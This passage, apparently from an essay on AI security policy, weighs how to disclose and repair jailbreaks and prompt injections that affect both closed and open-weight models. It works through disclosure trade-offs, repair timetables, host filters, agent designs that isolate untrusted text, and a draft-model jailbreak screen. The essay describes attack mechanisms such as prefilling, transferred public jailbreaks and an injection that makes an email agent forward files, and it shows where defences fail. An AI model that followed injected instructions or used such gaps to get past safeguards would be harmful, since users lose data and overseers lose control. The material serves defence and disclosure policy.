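Rough numbers can illustrate these considerations. Suppose that a prompt injection works on several companies' agents, that one open-weight developer has not heard of it, and that attackers have a 30% chance of discovering it independently. If they do, they will carry out 100 thefts from users of that developer's next model, or 20 if the developer has trained the model to resist the injection. A warning that the developer acts on therefore prevents 0.3 × 80 = 24 thefts on average. Suppose also that the warning adds a 2% risk of a leak, which would lead to 500 thefts across all the affected products. The warning then also causes 0.02 × 500 = 10 thefts on average.

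With these invented numbers, warning the developer is worthwhile only if the chance that it acts on the warning is above 42% (10 ÷ 24). The decision can therefore depend as much on the recipient's diligence as on its discretion. Struppek and colleagues used an old public jailbreak on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is a discouraging sign about DeepSeek's diligence because it could have found the jailbreak without anyone's help.

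Warning the open-weight developer is less risky if the closed developers hear first and fix their products, and the open-weight developer hears a few weeks later. A leak would then harm only users of models that are still vulnerable. If it would cause 100 thefts instead of 500, the expected harm from the warning falls from ten thefts to two. Even if the delay halves the benefit to 12 thefts prevented, the warning is worthwhile as long as the chance that the developer acts is above 17%. The delay is unfair to users of the open-weight model, and it does more harm if a new version comes out in the meantime, but a late warning is better for them than none.

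A warning can also contain less than the full attack. At a minimum, a developer could learn only that its model fails a certain kind of test, which would be of almost no use to an attacker. A description of the technique is more useful and more dangerous, and a large set of working prompts is the most useful and dangerous. Gray Swan's organisers took a middle course after their 2025 competition. They gave participating developers attacks on open-weight models but withheld most attacks on closed models from rival developers. They could extend that rule to Alibaba by sending it only the attacks that work on Qwen and fail on closed models. Alibaba has the most use for those attacks, and sharing them would pose little risk to anyone else. This would not help against attacks that work on every model, for which it is hardest to decide what to share.

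If a technique is already public, there is no good reason not to tell every developer whose model it affects, because nothing is left to leak. For private techniques, telling open-weight developers helps more with injections than with jailbreaks, because anyone with their own copy of a model can remove its safeguards by other means. Current bounties, severity scales and Anthropic's cyber channel have the wrong priority, since they all concentrate on jailbreaks.

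Transluce's provision for telling hosts helps when a developer does not respond, because a host can add a filter without waiting for the developer. Someone who finds an attack and gets no reply from Moonshot could still warn the companies that run Kimi for paying customers.

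## How a shared flaw is fixed once weights have been released

The developer of a closed model can fix a shared flaw for all its users at once, but nobody can do that for an open-weight model. Its developer can fix only future versions, so much of the work falls to the companies that host the model or build products on it. Deciding when to publish an attack is also hard, because a closed model may be fixed within weeks while some copies of an open one stay vulnerable permanently.

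### Two repair paths

Suppose that a researcher reports an attack that works on both a closed model and an open-weight one. The closed developer can respond in four steps:

1. It reproduces the attack and generates variants.
2. It trains a safety classifier to recognise them.
3. It checks how many ordinary requests the classifier blocks by mistake.
4. It turns the classifier on for every user.

Users don't have to do anything, or even know about the flaw. Anthropic took about three weeks to do this for Fable 5.

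The open-weight developer depends on other people:

1. It retrains the model, or trains a companion classifier to run beside it.
2. It publishes the result.
3. Each host decides whether to install it.
4. Each company that runs its own copy checks that its product still works with the new version, and then switches.
5. Copies whose owners do nothing stay as they were.

A popular model can have many hosts from the start. The software blogger Willison (2026) noted that the marketplace OpenRouter was offering Kimi K3 from seven providers on 27 July, the day its weights came out. If each of seven hosts independently has a 90% chance of installing a fix within a month, the chance that all of them do is only 48%. A jailbreaker can choose which host to use, so one without the fix is enough. But someone planting an injection can't choose the victim's host, so each host that installs the fix protects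 its own customers even if the others don't.

### What the developer can do

Retraining protects people who install the new version, if the training works. Meta trained SecAlign 70B to resist injections, but it did not stand out in Gray Swan's late-2025 competition. Dziemian and colleagues group it with Kimi K2, Qwen3 VL and DeepSeek V3.1 as generally less robust than the Claude and GPT models. Attacks on it also began to succeed more often at some point between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, perhaps because entrants had found a strategy that worked and kept using it.

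This shows that a model trained against injections can still be vulnerable to new ones. Meta's training may still have helped, but the competition didn't include a version of the model without it for comparison. Meta can train a better version, but only people who download it will benefit.

Willison quotes researchers who doubt that training can solve prompt injection while models still confuse the roles of different pieces of text, such as a user's request and a web page. They expect defence against injections to remain "a perpetual whack-a-mole game" until that changes. For an open-weight model, each new fix leaves more outdated copies in use.

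A companion classifier can protect old copies too, because it doesn't change the weights. But it works only where someone installs it, and a jailbreaker with a private copy will leave it out.

Developers can also remove dangerous knowledge before release, which is harder for an attacker to undo than a refusal. Moonshot did this with cyber-related material for Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept general coding skills, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow*. That may be why the model still did well on UK AISI's simulated networks. Removing knowledge also does little against prompt injections, since a hijacked agent needs no special knowledge to forward a file.

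### What the host can do

A host can put filters around an open-weight model, much as a closed developer does, but a crude filter can block many harmless prompts. In Agarwal's tests of Kimi K3, a copy without a filter refused 86.5% of unsafe prompts and 4% of harmless ones, while Moonshot's filtered service refused 98% of the unsafe prompts and 70% of the harmless ones. If the two kinds of prompt were equally common, the filtered service would refuse nearly six additional harmless prompts for every additional unsafe one. The model's reasoning setting also differed between the tests, but Agarwal attributes the refusals of harmless prompts to the filter because most of them came back as empty answers.

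Hosts can also look for patterns of misuse and close accounts. OpenAI revoked Agarwal's access during the audit for prohibited biological use, after test questions on biology had gone through its models. Agarwal found no answers that OpenAI had blocked because of the flag, so the monitoring stopped further use but not the answers that had triggered it. A customer banned by one Kimi host can open an account with another or download the weights.

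An easier measure is to restrict what customers control. A host could stop the attack in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* by not letting customers write the start of the model's answer. If it also kept control of the standing instructions, it would block two of the three methods that Struppek and colleagues used on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at least in the form they used. The old public jailbreak would still have worked, because it needed only an ordinary message.

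Such restrictions reduce misuse, but they also make transferred jailbreaks more useful. If a host blocks prefilling, an attacker who can't run a private copy of the model has more reason to try a jailbreak prompt that worked on another model.

### What the builder of an agent can do

A company that builds an agent on an open-weight model can protect its users even if the model never improves. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text away from the part of the system that chooses its actions. For an agent that summarises unread email, such a design could work like this:

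1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan: fetch the unread messages, summarise them, show the summary.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the messages and writes the summary.
3. Ordinary software carries out the plan and shows the summary to the user.

A hidden instruction to forward the user's tax documents reaches only the second model, which can't send anything. The attacker can still distort the summary, for instance by getting the model to leave out an urgent message. The design is also less useful when the user wants the agent to act on what it reads, as in "do what my landlord's email asks".

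Builders can also limit permissions, for example by requiring the user's approval before the agent sends a file. Approval has to come before the action because the agent's reply may show no sign of an attack afterwards. Dziemian and colleagues also think the full logs are too long and complex for people to check. Permissions can't stop an attack whose aim is something the agent must be able to do for its normal job, such as an email assistant marking messages as read.

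Leaving a model's reasoning on may also help a little, as it seemed to for Kimi K2 in the rerun of the competition's attacks.

The table shows where each defence interrupts the chain from hardening to harm.

| Defence | Who applies it | What it changes | Whom it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Developer | The attack stops working on the new version | People with old copies, or who remove the new version's safeguards |
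| Removing dangerous knowledge | Developer, before release | A successful jailbreak achieves less | Attackers who need only general skills |
| Companion classifier | Host or builder, if the developer supplies one | The attack stops working where someone installs it | Jailbreakers with private copies |
| Filters and monitoring | Host | The attack works less often, or for less time | Customers who move to another host |
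| Limits on customers' control | Host | Easier alternatives disappear, so a borrowed attack adds more | Attackers who need only an ordinary message |
| Separating untrusted text from commands | Builder | An injection can't choose the agent's actions | Attackers who only want to distort an answer |
| Limited permissions | Builder | A hijacked agent achieves less | Attackers whose aim is within the agent's permissions |

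None of these defences keeps attacks away from misusers. That depends on what people disclose, and when.

### Whether defences spread as attacks do

An attacker can copy a public prompt in seconds, but a defence protects a model only after someone has adapted, tested and installed it. FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards to encourage developers to adopt defences their competitors already use.

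Under version 1.0 of the standard, no known or easily discoverable jailbreak of the listed types should reliably get a model to help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The list contains the 67 techniques behind FAR.AI's leaderboard, which testers can combine in more than 100 million ways. Timm and colleagues stress that a model that meets the standard may still be insecure, but one that fails it lacks protection that other companies have already implemented.

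They recommend several layers of defence: filters on requests and answers, monitors for the model's reasoning, detectors for its internal activity, and training that gives the developer's instructions priority over the user's. They tested only closed models, but a company hosting an open-weight model could use most of these layers too. It could filter text and monitor the model's full reasoning, though it would have to fit a detector of internal activity to each model. Only the training comes with the weights, and the owner of a private copy can undo it. The standard could therefore apply to a company that offers Kimi as a service, but it would have little effect on downloaded copies.

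Defences have spread slowly even among large closed developers. Anthropic introduced its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced layered defences with ChatGPT Agent that July. A year later, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could still be jailbroken with combinations of mostly public techniques. Repairs can also work in some areas and not others. FAR.AI's expert attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 was about as vulnerable or more vulnerable in the other four areas.

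Safeguards can improve quickly, though. Davies reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to seven hours within six months. He attributes such gains to investment in engineering rather than to more intelligent models, so open-weight developers can't expect their models to become robust just by becoming more capable.

Defenders can also make use of the transfer of attacks. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, propose trying each prompt on a tiny model before a large one sees it:

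1. The tiny model writes 20 draft answers.
2. An existing safety classifier checks each draft together with the prompt. A refusal by the tiny model also counts as a sign of danger.
3. If more than 15% of the drafts raise an alarm, which means at least four of the 20, the system rejects the prompt. Otherwise it passes the prompt to the large model.

The researchers tested this with jailbreaks written for three larger open-weight models, including Llama 3 70B. The best version of the screen missed 32.4% fewer jailbreaks on average than the same classifier reading only the prompt. The reduction was 57% for nonsense suffixes but less than 8% for AutoDAN, a method whose prompts read more like ordinary language.

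An alternative is to let the large model answer and then check the answer. The screen missed 17.4% fewer jailbreaks on average than this alternative, though results varied widely. The screen rejected attacks in 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, while the alternative took more than 334 seconds in the slowest case. All three approaches handled about 98% of harmless prompts correctly.

That last figure may be optimistic, because the harmless prompts were everyday problems rather than borderline requests such as legitimate security work. The jailbreak methods also date from 2023. Cai and colleagues argue that differences in vocabulary between the two models make it hard to write a prompt that jailbreaks the large one without the tiny one detecting it. But a cipher that only the large model can decode might evade detection.

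The study is weaker evidence for downward transfer than it seems. Suffixes made for large models got unsafe answers from the smallest ones up to 88% of the time, even though such suffixes usually transfer badly. But one of those small models, OPT-125M, has no safety training, so it may have answered harmful requests without a jailbreak. This doesn't matter to a defender, since the drafts reveal a prompt's purpose either way. Any host could add the screen to any model, because it doesn't need access to the large model's weights.

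### One attack, three timetables

Coordinated disclosure assumes that a fix will have reached most users by some date, after which it is reasonably safe to publish. With open weights, there may be no such date. Suppose that a prompt injection works on a closed model and on an open-weight one, which seven hosts offer and 1,000 companies run on their own machines. Suppose also that once a retrained version is available, half of the companies still using the old one switch every 90 days. The repair might go like this:

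| Day | Closed model | Hosted open-weight model | Private copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer receives the report | The developer and the hosts receive the report | 1,000 companies are exposed and don't know it |
| 14 | A classifier protects every user | Two of the seven hosts have added a filter | 1,000 exposed |
| 90 | Protected | The developer publishes a retrained version, and all the hosts have adopted it | 1,000 exposed, but now able to switch |
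| 180 | Protected | Protected | 500 exposed |
| 360 | Protected | Protected | 125 exposed |

The embargo could end on day 14 for the closed model and on day 90 for the hosted one, but no date is safe for every private copy. Publishing on day 14 would endanger the customers of five hosts and all 1,000 companies, and waiting until day 90 would still endanger the companies.

By day 360 only 125 companies would remain exposed. The drawback of waiting that long is that companies could have protected themselves much earlier, by limiting their agents' permissions, if they had known of the danger. Nobody has a complete list of who runs private copies, so a public warning may be the only way to reach them.

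A jailbreak would need a different timetable. The embargo could end once the closed developer and the hosts had finished their repairs. Keeping the jailbreak secret for longer because of private copies would achieve little, since people who want to misuse those copies can already remove the safeguards.

### How much to publish

The main reason to publish soon after the closed developer's fix is to pressure everyone else to fix the flaw too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave observe that some researchers publish flaws to force a rapid repair when private reporting fails. Publication also informs hosts and builders whom nobody thought to warn. But it doesn't guarantee a repair. For example, an old public jailbreak still worked on DeepSeek's newer model.

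FAR.AI's general policy is to tell developers about flaws they can patch and to share unpatched or unpatchable ones with the wider community, so that companies and policymakers can respond. Transluce's policy, by contrast, allows it to withhold details of unpatchable flaws in open-weight models. Which policy is better depends on whether defenders or attackers would make more use of the details.

The case for waiting longer is strongest when hosts are still working on fixes and the attack is ready to use. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking. A working prompt would help a group like that more than it would help an expert who could write one.

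One compromise is to publish a general description of a jailbreak without the prompt. *from safety research prompt to cross model universal* does this for a jailbreak that worked on several companies' models. Its author found the jailbreak and reported it where a disclosure channel existed before publishing the description, but worried that even this might help someone reconstruct the attack, which combined techniques that others had already published.

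FAR.AI's experience suggests the worry is reasonable. Timm and colleagues rewrote most of the public jailbreaks they collected because they expected developers to have blocked the exact wording. They think a jailbreak's mechanism, rather than its wording, is what carries over. A description of that mechanism may therefore give an expert most of what they need without giving a beginner a prompt to paste.

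Timm and colleagues sent frontier companies an unredacted version of their report before publishing a redacted one. Governments, safety institutes, frontier developers and established security researchers can request the full version. A similar arrangement for an attack on an open-weight model would need to include the companies that host the model, which are not on that list.

Invented numbers can show what the choice depends on. Suppose that 1,000 companies run agents vulnerable to an injection, and compare three options over the following year:

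| What the finder publishes | Chance that attackers obtain the attack | Companies still exposed | Expected number of companies at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 1,000 | 200 |
| A general description | 40% | 400 | 160 |
| The full text | 100% | 300 | 300 |

The general description is the best option only because it persuades 600 companies to protect themselves. If fewer than 500 did so, silence would be safer. A finder can make the description more likely to reduce harm by writing mainly about the remedy. For example, a builder can act on advice to require approval before an agent sends files, while an attacker learns very little from it about how the injection works.
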